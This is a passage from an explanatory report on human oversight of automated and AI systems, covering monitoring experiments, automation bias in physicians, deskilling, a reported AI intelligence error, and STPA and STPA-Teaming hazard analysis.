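#### The drone-delivery simulation

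Pritchett's group at Penn State later used the same simulation software to study how well monitoring works. Neogi and colleagues describe the test, which simulated one day of a service that delivers cookies by drone. Five electric drones flew 30 missions, totalling 60 flights. One drone had a degraded battery and, if nobody noticed, would eventually take off without enough energy to complete its flight. The researchers varied how information was distributed across the team and when monitoring took place. They also compared basic, full and extended monitoring, counting correct detections and false alarms.

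No form of monitoring was perfect. Accuracy varied significantly with who had which information and when they checked it. For example, a monitor who sees the battery's charge but not the next route cannot tell whether the charge is enough. A check early in the day may come before a fault is noticeable, and a check after take-off may be too late.

Accuracy also depended on the standard the researchers used to judge it. One standard was whether the operation met its objective, and another was how closely it followed an idealised model of the process. For example, a battery may drain faster than the model predicts but still hold enough charge for a short flight. An alert about it would be correct by the model's standard, but a false alarm to someone who only needs to know whether the drone can finish its flight.

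More monitoring added to each agent's workload and to the information that agents had to exchange, so it was not a simple solution. When agents were busy, they put off monitoring until it was too late to help. In real operations, people may not notice this, because a skipped check usually has no immediate consequences, unlike a late delivery. Airline crews guard against this with procedures that explicitly require cross-checks, and Neogi and colleagues suggest that new kinds of operation may need similar procedures.

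Neogi and colleagues simulated the agents and do not give the detection rates, so an analyst cannot use their study to estimate how often a real supervisor would miss a fault. The study is still a good reason to reject any safety case that assumes perfect monitoring.

#### Reducing the burden

Designers can make the monitoring easier, remove the mismatch or ask less of the person. How much they can expect from monitoring depends partly on how good people are at it. Pritchett, citing a 1951 report by the US National Research Council, said that people are poor monitors. Neogi and colleagues read the same report more narrowly, as finding that people are poor *passive* monitors. If they are right, a supervisor with suitable information and an active part in the work might do considerably better than one who just watches a screen.

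Pritchett wants machines to detect when they are nearing their limits and alert a person. Such an alert would have been useful in Tempe, where the system kept changing its classification of the pedestrian for about four seconds. Uber could have treated those changes as a reason to alert the driver. But alerts only help with problems the machine can detect, so they cannot entirely replace monitoring.

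Designers also need to examine the whole team, because authority can have gaps and overlaps as well as mismatches. Researchers at MIT have developed a hazard analysis method, STPA-Teaming, to look for all three.

### Real and token involvement

Some organisations add a person to an automated process without giving that person much influence over it. Chiodo and colleagues describe this problem mathematically. They treat the machine as a program that sometimes pauses to consult an "oracle", a term from computability theory for an outside source that answers questions. The human is the oracle. If *T* is the program and *f* represents the human's answers, *T^f* is what the two compute together.

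A question counts as a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible results. The person can also stop the program, but this does not count as a different result, because the program then produces no output. The researchers distinguish three arrangements, which they illustrate with a route planner for a driver:

- In trivial monitoring, the program asks no real queries, so *T^f* is the same whatever the person answers, unless the person stops it. The planner offers one route, which the driver can accept or reject.
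- In endpoint action, the program asks one real query and the answer becomes the output. If the program turns an input *x* into a question *q(x)*, the result is *f(q(x))*. The planner offers several routes and the driver picks one.
- In involved interaction, the program asks more than one real query, possibly with no fixed limit, and later questions can depend on earlier answers. The driver helps to decide where and when to travel, what kind of route to take and how many stops to make.

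The mathematics does not capture everything that matters to a person. For example, twenty yes-or-no questions can produce about a million combinations of answers. A program could in principle replace the questions with a single list of routes, but no driver could use a list that long.

Asking a person many questions does not prove that their involvement is real, because the program may ignore or even reverse the answers, or many small interactions may barely change the output. Analysts can look for influence by running the same case again with different human answers. If the output changes, the person had some influence. If it does not, the involvement may be token, but analysts would need to examine the program itself to be sure, since another case might give a different result.

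Chiodo and colleagues class the Tempe car as a case of trivial monitoring, because the driver could brake or take the wheel but could not otherwise change the system's decisions. The label is somewhat misleading about safety, since a person who can only stop a machine may still prevent a death, and the researchers themselves call this a crucial safety role. The driver also has to control the car after stopping the program, because the car is still moving.

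The mathematical model also treats the oracle's answer as instantaneous, whereas people need time to respond. The researchers address this delay separately, in a list of ways such arrangements fail. These failures can come from the machine, the workflow, the interface, the person or outside pressures, and the researchers find all five causes in the Tempe case. A real query therefore does not guarantee a useful safeguard.

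They generally favour involved interaction, because each question reveals something about what the machine is doing. But after an accident, investigators may struggle to work out which human or machine decision mattered most. Chiodo and colleagues consider this trade-off between explanation and responsibility unavoidable. They may be right about causal responsibility, but designers can still assign roles in advance, even if nobody can later measure how much each decision contributed.

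### Blame and the case for naming someone

Critics of human oversight argue that it often protects the machine by leaving the operator to take the blame. Chiodo and colleagues use Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when a system fails, which allows a faulty machine to stay in use. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Ryan and colleagues use a similar term, "liability sink", from work by Lawton and colleagues on doctors who use AI. Both terms describe people who are held responsible for machine outputs that they did not create and may not understand.

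Ryan and colleagues found signs of this problem in a medical tool they are developing. It predicts whether a patient with type 2 diabetes has a high or low risk of a related condition, or of an event such as a heart attack, in the next six months. The clinician can disregard the prediction. Using their guide words, the researchers identified possible errors from incomplete training data and from bugs in the software tools. In four of the seven rows of this analysis that they published, the proposed safeguards include the clinician's own expertise.

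One of those rows covers cases where the AI is right and the clinician disagrees. Giving priority to the clinician's judgement would then preserve a mistake. In other cases, the clinician may have little chance of spotting the tool's error. The tool lists the patient data that most influenced its prediction, but some factors can carry similar weight whether the predicted risk is high or low. Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that the extra checks could overload clinicians and lengthen consultations, and that the tool may increase clinicians' burden of risk instead of reducing it.

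The Tempe driver is a less clear example of unfair blame. The warning came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to brake in response, but the driver's job was to watch the road. An attentive driver might have seen the pedestrian in time. However, the driver could not fix the software or bring back the second safety driver. The driver deserved some of the blame, but it is hard to justify an outcome in which only the driver was convicted and no court examined Uber's failures.

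Chiodo and colleagues suggest that courts could share liability more widely. They point to British cases about mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, in which several employers had exposed the same worker and nobody could prove whose asbestos had caused the disease. The courts made each employer pay in proportion to the exposure it had caused. This would be harder for an AI accident, because a bad staffing decision and a software fault can't be measured in the same unit.

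Some philosophers think it can be better to hold nobody responsible. Ryan and colleagues cite Munch and colleagues, who argued in 2023 that gaps in responsibility can spare people unfair blame, and that handing decisions to AI can relieve them of a burden. Ryan and colleagues reject leaving such gaps alone and want to clarify roles, so that organisations can learn from mistakes and people do not end up in jobs where they are likely to face unfair blame. They also support a "just culture", in which staff can report incidents without fear of blame. Clear records can also protect engineers by showing that they worked carefully.

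Ryan and colleagues have the stronger case, because a task assigned to nobody is easily left undone. But naming someone improves safety only if that person has the authority, information and time to do the job. If a supervisor lacks any of these, the designers should provide it or give the responsibility to someone who has all three. In Tempe, the company could have made one manager responsible for keeping drivers attentive, with control over staffing and equipment and the power to put a second person in each car or take the cars off the road.

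## How people fail when they supervise machines

A supervisor can have the authority, information and time to correct a machine and still fail to do so. Many of these failures follow patterns an assessor can look for in advance, though the evidence is uneven. Recent experiments concentrate on people who follow wrong advice from an AI, and most of the participants are doctors. Much of the best evidence on rare faults, boredom and mode confusion is more than ten years old. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who use AI agents, points out that most research on oversight is either conceptual or based on artificial tasks with proxy measures. The percentages below therefore measure errors under test conditions, and an analyst should not use them as failure rates in a safety case.

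### Lapses of attention when faults are rare

People searching for something rare often miss it when it appears. They give up sooner and become more willing to conclude that nothing is wrong. Anyone who supervises a reliable machine is looking for rare faults, so making a machine more reliable can make its remaining faults harder to catch.

People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it rarely appears. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to find tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

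Fleck and Mitroff argued in 2007 that many of these misses happened because people pressed the "nothing there" key out of habit. When they let volunteers correct their last answer, most of the effect disappeared. Two years later, Van Wert and colleagues used harder images that looked more like real luggage and found that people still missed many rare targets, even when they could correct their answers. Letting people undo an answer therefore fixes some errors, but not those where they never saw the fault.

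Long uneventful periods make lapses more likely, but a lapse does not need hours to develop. The Tempe driver's came within 19 minutes.

These results also affect how an assessor should read other experiments. Researchers often make half of the machine's outputs wrong, because they would otherwise need thousands of cases to observe enough errors. Participants in these studies see faults far more often than working supervisors do, and may be more alert as a result.

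### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or its lack of a warning, even when other evidence shows that the machine is wrong. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) separates errors of commission, in which people follow incorrect advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the machine did not flag. Both can arise from the sensible habit of checking less when a machine is usually right. This saves time and effort, but it makes people less likely to catch the machine's mistakes.

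#### Acting on wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, tested whether training in AI protects doctors from this bias. The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted the AI.

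The physicians who received only sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed ones on three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. This is an average across all six cases, so if the two groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the flawed advice lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points.

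The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone, or merely lacked the help that good advice gave the others. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes another experiment, with 223 health professionals, that did make this comparison. Incorrect AI recommendations made them significantly less accurate than they were unaided.

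In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians to answer 16 dermatology questions each. For every question, the physician first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer and its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported the AI's answer, and gave a final answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing the AI's answers, the physicians corrected 110 of their wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

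In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where they judged that no citation supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one citation seemed to support it. These groups are small, and the researchers did not assign citations at random, so some physicians may have found the AI's answer persuasive first and then read the citations generously. Still, citations can make a wrong answer harder to reject.

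An older experiment, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, found a much stronger effect. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers were accurate 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy dropped from 82.3% to 45.5%. The AI was fictional, so the experiment measured how readers responded to advice they believed came from a machine.

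Later studies have mostly reported smaller numbers. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* tested people reading X-ray images and found that incorrect AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 among students. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, and they abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%.

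An analyst has to check the denominator of such a percentage. The 7% covers all assessments, including those in which the AI was right and could do no damage. The same denominator would make Chanda and colleagues' result look mild, since 23 harmful changes are only 3% of 736 decisions. But when the AI was wrong and the physician had been right, the physician deferred to the AI in 17 of 48 cases, or 35%. A hazard assessment needs this second kind of figure because it has to establish what the person does once the machine has failed.

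Doctors do not always defer to machines. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, compared the notes of physicians who had help from a chatbot with those of physicians who did not. A classifier could barely tell the notes apart, and the investigators found no sign that physicians had copied the chatbot's assessments. This is reassuring about routine copying, but nobody planted serious errors in the trial, so it does not establish whether the physicians would have caught one.

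#### Missing what the machine did not flag

People who supervise AI agents often receive finished work, rather than a recommendation to accept or reject, and have to find out whether it contains a defect. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing an agent that wrote software. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely.

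Suppose an agent writes a program to total a shop's sales and tests it only on ordinary purchases. The supervisor reruns the tests and they all pass. If the program adds refunds instead of subtracting them, rerunning those tests will not reveal the mistake, but a single test with a refund would.

*Looks Fine to Me* gives employers good reason not to rely on activity logs or supervisors' own confidence as evidence of oversight, because neither shows whether the supervisor examined anything that could have exposed the fault. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite similar shortcuts among experienced developers, who assume that code is correct if it passes its unit tests (checks of small parts of a program) and treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what the agent will do.

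### The false report about a Chinese ship

In September 2026 CNN disclosed a military case in which an AI's error got past its first user. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) wrote that an intelligence report had circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program.

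Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, relays CNN's account that an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. Military aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the error and stopped the operation. Two of CNN's four unnamed sources said armed personnel were preparing to board. CNN could not determine what the ship was actually carrying, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions.

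The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that the analyst missed the error and commanders treated the report as accurate. Neither account covers what the analyst checked, whether anyone reviewed the report before it circulated, or what prompted officials to look again.

Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, calls the case an apparent textbook example of automation bias, but acknowledges that no one knows exactly how the analyst used the AI. Automation bias is a plausible explanation, but so is a lack of time or of any procedure for checking. To distinguish between these explanations, investigators would need to know what contrary evidence the analyst had or could easily have obtained.

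The second use of AI deserves as much attention as the first. Readers know to be careful with an answer when they can see it came from a chatbot. When the same answer appears in the usual format, they lose that cue, and each later reader may assume someone else has checked it. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that some officers failed to question their sources long before AI, but that AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of where the data came from. The people who stopped the operation did so by going back to the source data.

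### Distrust and disuse

People can also ignore a machine that is right. Human factors researchers call this disuse, and according to *Trusting the Tool*, false alarms often cause it. When faults are rare, most of the alarms from even a good detector can be false. Suppose one case in 1,000 has a fault, and a detector catches every fault but sounds in 1% of normal cases. In 1,000 cases it will sound about eleven times, and about ten of those alarms will be false. An operator who has heard that many false alarms is likely to react slowly to a real one.

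In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those overrides were correct, because the alerts did not apply to the patient. But a doctor who has dismissed dozens of irrelevant alerts may also dismiss an important one.

A more recent experiment by Chanda and colleagues also measured rejected advice. In 171 decisions, the physician was wrong at first and the AI was right, and in 61 of these the physician did not adopt the AI's answer. In 33 of the 61, the physician had judged that none of the citations supported the answer, which is a fair reason for caution.

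Participants in this experiment therefore lost more correct answers by rejecting good advice (61) than by accepting bad advice (17). The balance would differ with a less accurate AI, and one kind of error may harm patients more than the other. But a safety team that simply urges staff to be sceptical could easily make the overall result worse.

### Mode confusion

Many machines respond differently to the same command depending on which mode they are in. A person who is mistaken about the mode can enter the command they intended and get a result they did not expect. In January 1992 an Air Inter Airbus A320 crashed into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. The crew had probably meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in its other descent mode, in which the same digits commanded 3,300 feet per minute, roughly four times as fast.

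Confusion is more likely if a machine has many modes, changes mode by itself, or shows the current mode only in small print. MCAS did not even have an indicator of its own, so when the Lion Air crew retracted the flaps, no display showed that this had enabled it again.

Good recent experiments on mode confusion are scarce. In *Pilots' monitoring strategies and performance on automated flight decks* (2007), Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens tracked the eye movements of 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots during a one-hour simulated flight. The pilots watched basic information such as speed and altitude far more than the mode display. They often failed to verify a mode they had selected or to notice when the aircraft changed modes on its own, and some read the display correctly without working out what it meant for the flight. Showing the mode on a display is therefore weak evidence that the crew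 knows which mode the aircraft is in.

AI agents can create the same problem. A coding agent may ask for approval before each command in one session and run commands freely in the next. A developer who has forgotten which setting is active may wait for an approval request while the agent is already running commands.

### Too much work and too little

Supervisors become overloaded when a machine produces more than they can examine. Mitchell and colleagues explain that the user of an AI agent has to follow its plan, choice of tools and intermediate results, which appear faster than anyone can review them. The agent also keeps asking for permission to continue, and people develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve, so adding approval requests can make each approval less reliable as a check.

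Time pressure may make people's errors larger without making them more frequent. In the tumour-cell experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts gave up correct judgements in roughly 7% of assessments, about as often with time pressure as without it. But under pressure, their estimates in such cases were further from the truth. There were too few cases for a formal statistical test, so this is only a hint, but it suggests that assessors should record the size of errors as well as their number.

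Too little work also causes trouble. In *Boredom and distraction in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control* (2013), Cummings and colleagues had volunteers supervise simulated drones for four hours. The drones needed input only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, and the volunteers were distracted almost half the time. The second-best performer, who scored only 1% below the best, was distracted for nearly a third of the session but switched back to the screen often enough to help when needed.

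That strategy works if problems develop slowly enough to be caught at the next glance. A drone that needs a new route can usually wait a minute, but the Tempe driver had only seconds. An assessor should therefore compare the longest likely gap in attention with how quickly a fault can become dangerous. Average workload over a shift will not reveal this, because a quiet hour and a frantic minute can average out to a level that looks comfortable.

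### Loss of skill

People who stop doing a task may become worse at it, which makes them less able to notice when the machine does it badly. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because better automation leaves the operator less prepared for its failures.

In 2025, a widely discussed colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues added evidence for this old argument. They asked whether exposure to AI affects how well doctors perform without it (Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. *The Hospitalist* reports that the researchers used records from four Polish centres that had introduced AI for detecting polyps at the end of 2021.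 In examinations without AI, the detection rate was 28.4% before AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards, a fall of about a fifth.

Loss of skill could explain this, but the study cannot prove it. Once the centres had AI, they chose at random which examinations would use it, but not which doctors would be exposed to it, so the researchers had to compare two periods. Changes in patients, staff or workload between the periods could also have lowered the rate.

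The fall was larger in centres that had started with higher rates. The researchers took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors can be affected. The larger fall may also be partly a statistical effect, because centres with unusually high rates in one period tend to have rates closer to the average in the next, whatever tools they use.

Other evidence points the opposite way. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls a study by Okumura and colleagues a reassuring signal about AI-assisted colonoscopy. Doctors might well learn from a system that keeps pointing out growths they would have overlooked. A prospective study, in which researchers decide in advance whom to follow and what to measure, separates learning from loss of skill better. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues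 (2026) took that approach with doctors at different levels of experience.

Some skills fade more than others. In 2014 Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator and found that their ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand had held up reasonably well. The thinking needed for manual flying, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position, was more vulnerable and seemed to depend on how actively the pilots followed what the automation was doing. A test that covers only hand control could therefore miss the decline in these thinking skills, which matters most.

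Skill loss matters to a safety assessment wherever the safety case relies on the person to work without the machine or to overrule it. A hospital that uses AI in every examination may find more adenomas overall than before, but it should not assume that its doctors can match their old results when the software fails.

### Are people simply bad monitors?

Early experiments seemed to support Pritchett's view that people are poor monitors. In 1948 Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report when it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed about one jump in six during the first half-hour and about one in four after that. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), a paper on delegating work to AI agents, still credits Bainbridge with observing that automation leaves people with the role they are worst at.

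But few real jobs are as passive as Mackworth's task, and Neogi and colleagues limit the claim to passive monitoring. His volunteers had nothing to do between the pointer's jumps, could not influence the pointer and had no other information about when to expect a jump.

Experiments on cockpit automation also show how much monitoring depends on working conditions. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced "complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh gave volunteers a simplified flight simulation in which automation monitored the engines and sometimes failed. Volunteers missed many failures when they also had to steer and manage fuel, especially if the automation had been consistently reliable. They caught most failures when watching the engines was their only task, so the arrangement of the work must explain much of the difference.

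But keeping people active does not by itself solve the problem. The 36 people in *Looks Fine to Me* were busy throughout and still missed defects, because they ran the wrong checks. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study were also active, answering first, then examining the sources and deciding. They resisted wrong advice well when the citations looked weak, but poorly when the citations looked strong.

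Across these studies, people tended to do better when they could see something that distinguished a fault from normal operation and had attention to spare for it. A supervisor who lacks such a cue will probably miss the fault, whether bored or busy. An assessment therefore shouldn't rely on the general claim that people are bad monitors, or count an active role for the supervisor as a safeguard in itself. The analyst has to name the evidence that would reveal each fault and show that the supervisor will look at it in time.

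### Remedies with measured effects

Training is the most common remedy, and the evidence for it is mixed. The physicians in Pakistan had taken a 20-hour course on AI and still did worse when given flawed advice. The study had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may have helped somewhat, but it did not fully protect them.

Experience in the job itself has stronger support. In Dratsch and colleagues' study, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as beginners when the machine's suggestion was wrong. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast imaging with 20 residents, the odds of automation bias were about 91% lower at the higher level of radiological training. With so few residents, the true effect could be considerably smaller. These results also make loss of skill more worrying,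 because expertise appears to be one of the better protections against a machine's mistakes.

*Trusting the Tool* summarises research in which explanations increased over-reliance on AI, and other research in which they reduced it because checking the AI's output was easier than doing the task alone. A link to the exact sentence that gives a drug's maximum dose lets a doctor verify the dose in seconds. A fluent paragraph about why the dose is appropriate mostly adds claims that the doctor has to take on trust. Designers should therefore test whether an explanation helps people reject wrong outputs, not just whether they like it or feel they understand.

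Forced checks, such as requiring people to record their own decision before they see the AI's recommendation, have a better record. According to *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that this requirement reduced over-reliance, but that people preferred and trusted designs without it. Staff who dislike a check may rush through it or find a way round it, so the benefit in an experiment may not last in daily work. The requirement also doesn't eliminate over-reliance. When Chanda and colleagues required an initial answer from every physician, physicians still abandoned 17 of 48 correct answers after receiving wrong advice.

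Warnings about individual cases can also work. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians trained in AI diagnosed six cases with optional help from ChatGPT. As in the earlier trial, three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and a numerical rating and traffic light for each recommendation. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group without the warnings. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9, so the benefit could be small or substantial. The trial cannot show which part of the warning produced it.

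The traffic light was based on the average rating of three language models from different families. The light is useful as long as the models make different mistakes. If all three share the error in the original recommendation, the physician sees a green light beside wrong advice and may trust that advice more than if there had been no light.

In 2007, Wolfe's group found a partial remedy for missed rare faults. Short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people stay alert to rare targets afterwards. Such practice is also likely to cause more false alarms, because people who are readier to report faults will report some that are not there.

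Mitchell and colleagues also recommend measures such as rotating supervisors, training them to recognise fatigue, and preserving their skills through regular practice. These ideas are sensible, but the paper supports them only with arguments, not tests. A developer who relies on one of them in a safety case should measure its effect with the people, machine and kinds of fault that the case covers.

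## Finding unsafe combinations of human and machine actions

Whether a person's lapse is dangerous often depends on what the machine is doing at the time. A drone operator can safely look away for ten seconds while the drone holds its course, but not if the drone has just handed over control. Older methods of hazard analysis are poorly suited to finding such combinations because they are mainly used to find parts that break.

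### Accidents in which nothing breaks

In a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list how each part of a system can fail and what would happen next. In a fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and work back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. As Leveson and Thomas explain in *STPA Handbook* (2018), such methods assume that parts behave the same way alone as they do together, and that feedback between them does not matter. These assumptions are accurate enough for older electromechanical equipment, but not for a pilot and software that react to each other.

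Their examples include the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensitive sensors in the legs detected contact with the ground. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but the software requirements did not mention it. The software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface, although neither the sensors nor the software had broken.

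In Moscow in 2012, a Tupolev airliner touched down softly in a crosswind, and the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate. Without that signal, the thrust reversers, which redirect engine thrust forwards to slow the aircraft, could not deploy. The pilots expected them to deploy as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner. This drove the aircraft forwards, and it hit a highway embankment.

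An FMEA of the Tupolev might well have listed "reversers do not deploy", with a longer landing run as the effect. To foresee the accident, analysts would also have had to ask what the pilots would do while they wrongly believed the reversers were working. High power would have been the right choice if the reversers had been working.

Analysts can also mistake a design problem for a human one. Pilots at the University of Graz kept breaking the pedals of a flight simulator, although identical pedals survived in real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it comes to a stop, but the simulator software did not reproduce this dip, so pilots braked harder and longer than necessary. Retraining the pilots or strengthening the pedals would not have supplied the missing cue.

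### STPA step by step

Nancy Leveson of MIT developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find, during design, unsafe combinations of human and machine actions. It treats safety as a control problem. People and machines have to keep the system within safe limits, and accidents happen when they control it inadequately, whether or not anything has failed.

For example, an automated ship is approaching its berth, and an operator in a control centre on shore is about to take over. The ship is 200 metres from the quay, moving at 2 metres per second (about four knots), and needs 100 metres to stop with its engines in full reverse. Either the operator or the automation must therefore start braking within 50 seconds.

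#### Losses and hazards

The analyst first lists the losses to prevent, such as injuries and damage to the ship or quay, and then the hazards that could lead to them. Here the main hazard is the ship moving towards the quay too fast to stop in the remaining distance. Leveson and Thomas advise against listing "operator is distracted" or "engine failure" as hazards, because these are causes, and analysts who start from particular causes easily overlook others. They suggest no more than about seven to ten hazards at this stage. Reversing each hazard gives a safety constraint, in this case that the ship must always be able to stop before it reaches the quay.

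#### The control structure

Next, the analyst draws a diagram of who can command what and what information comes back. The operator can command the engines directly or instruct the automation, which also commands the engines. The ship sends video, speed and position to the shore. The analyst then lists each controller's responsibilities and the information needed to carry them out. The diagram alone may show that someone has to make a decision without the necessary information.

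An arrow from the operator to the engines means only that the operator can send a command. The command may not arrive, and the engines may not respond. A person may also ignore an instruction from the machine, sometimes for good reason, so the analyst does not assume that instructions in either direction will be followed.

STPA treats both the person and the automation as controllers. Every controller acts on its understanding of the process it controls, which engineers call a process model in a machine and a mental model in a person. Either can be wrong. For example, the operator may believe that the automation is still braking when it is not.

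#### Unsafe control actions

The analyst then considers each command and asks when it would create a hazard. There are four possibilities, shown here for the operator's command to reverse the engines:

- The operator does not give the command when the ship is approaching too fast and nothing else is slowing it.
- The operator gives the command while the ship still needs speed to steer past a breakwater.
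- The operator gives the command too late, when the ship is less than 100 metres from the quay.
- The operator stops reversing before the ship has slowed enough, or continues until it moves backwards.

Each entry states the circumstances, because they determine whether reversing the engines is safe. Leveson and Thomas write that these four types are provably complete. The analyst's list can still have gaps, because someone who forgets the breakwater will not write the second entry.

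An unsafe action stays on the list even if a safeguard might prevent the harm. The analyst cannot remove the late command just because a colleague would probably notice the delay. This rule is stricter than Boeing's assessment of MCAS, where an expected pilot response justified a lower severity rating. The drawback is a long list that includes some very unlikely events.

#### Causal scenarios

Finally, the analyst asks why each unsafe action might happen. A trained operator might fail to reverse the engines because the display still shows "automatic" several seconds after the automation has released control of them. Or the display might be correct, but the operator thinks "automatic" means that the automation is controlling both speed and steering when it is only steering. Or the procedure might require the operator to wait for a speed alarm that comes too late. The first problem calls for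 a faster signal, the second for a clearer label and the third for a better procedure. An analyst who recorded all three as "operator error" would probably recommend more training instead.

The analyst also has to explain how a correct command could fail to work. The link to the ship might drop it, or the engines might still be taking commands only from the automation.

Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023), in *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory*, give the example of a fleet of drones for which software proposes a plan and an operator has to approve it. The operator might approve the plan too late for it to serve the mission. This could happen if the software updates the plan so often that the operator is always reviewing a new version. The team could then fail to act in time even if every update improves the plan and the operator reviews each one carefully.

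### STPA-Teaming

In standard STPA, analysts look for unsafe actions one controller at a time. But during the ship's handover, two controllers can command the same engines, so if the operator does not brake, the result depends on whether the automation does. Andrew Kopeikin, working with Leveson and NASA's Natasha Neogi, extended STPA to cover unsafe combinations of actions.

Analysts using this extension, STPA-Teaming, look for gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority. The table applies it to the ship at 200 metres from the quay.

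| Automation | Operator | Result | Problem to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not brake | Does not brake | The ship hits the quay | Gap: each leaves braking to the other |
| Brakes | Does not brake | The ship stops if the automation keeps braking long enough | Transfer: the automation may release the engines too early |
| Does not brake | Brakes | The ship stops if the engines accept the operator's command | Mismatch: the operator is responsible for berthing, but the automation may still control the engines |
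| Brakes | Brakes | The commands may add up, so the ship stops short and drifts in the wind | Overlap: neither allows for the other's command |

Only the first row is always dangerous. Whether the other three are safe depends on details that a description such as "the operator takes over for berthing" leaves out.

Kopeikin and colleagues also check the timing of commands. For two controllers and two commands, they check eight possible orders, such as one controller ending its command before the other starts. If the automation stops braking before the operator starts, the ship loses two metres of its 100-metre margin every second. If the operator starts first, the two commands overlap.

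#### Limiting the number of combinations

The table has four rows because each of the two controllers has one command to give or withhold. With *n* controllers that can each give *m* commands, there are *2^(n × m)* combinations. Two controllers with two commands each have 16. If a tug joins the ship as a third controller and each controller has four commands, there are 4,096 combinations, not counting differences in timing.

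Kopeikin developed an algorithm that keeps the number of combinations manageable by starting with a more abstract description, and that automates part of the listing. In the ship and tug example, an analyst can first treat the whole team as one controller and ask only whether anyone gives each command, which leaves 16 combinations. The analyst can drop any that are safe whoever acts, and then work out who does what in the rest.

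A description can also be too abstract. "Someone brakes" covers both the automation braking alone and the automation and operator braking together, and the second case may leave the ship drifting. Analysts therefore need to check an entry for dangerous cases before they drop it.

#### Nine ways of working together

To explain why an unsafe combination might occur, the analyst considers nine features of teamwork, which the researchers call collaborative dynamics. The right-hand column applies them to the ship.

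| Dynamic | Meaning | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive alignment | Members have matching pictures of the situation | The operator thinks the automation is braking, but it is not |
| Lateral coordination | Members coordinate without one commanding the other | Two ships turn towards the same side to avoid each other |
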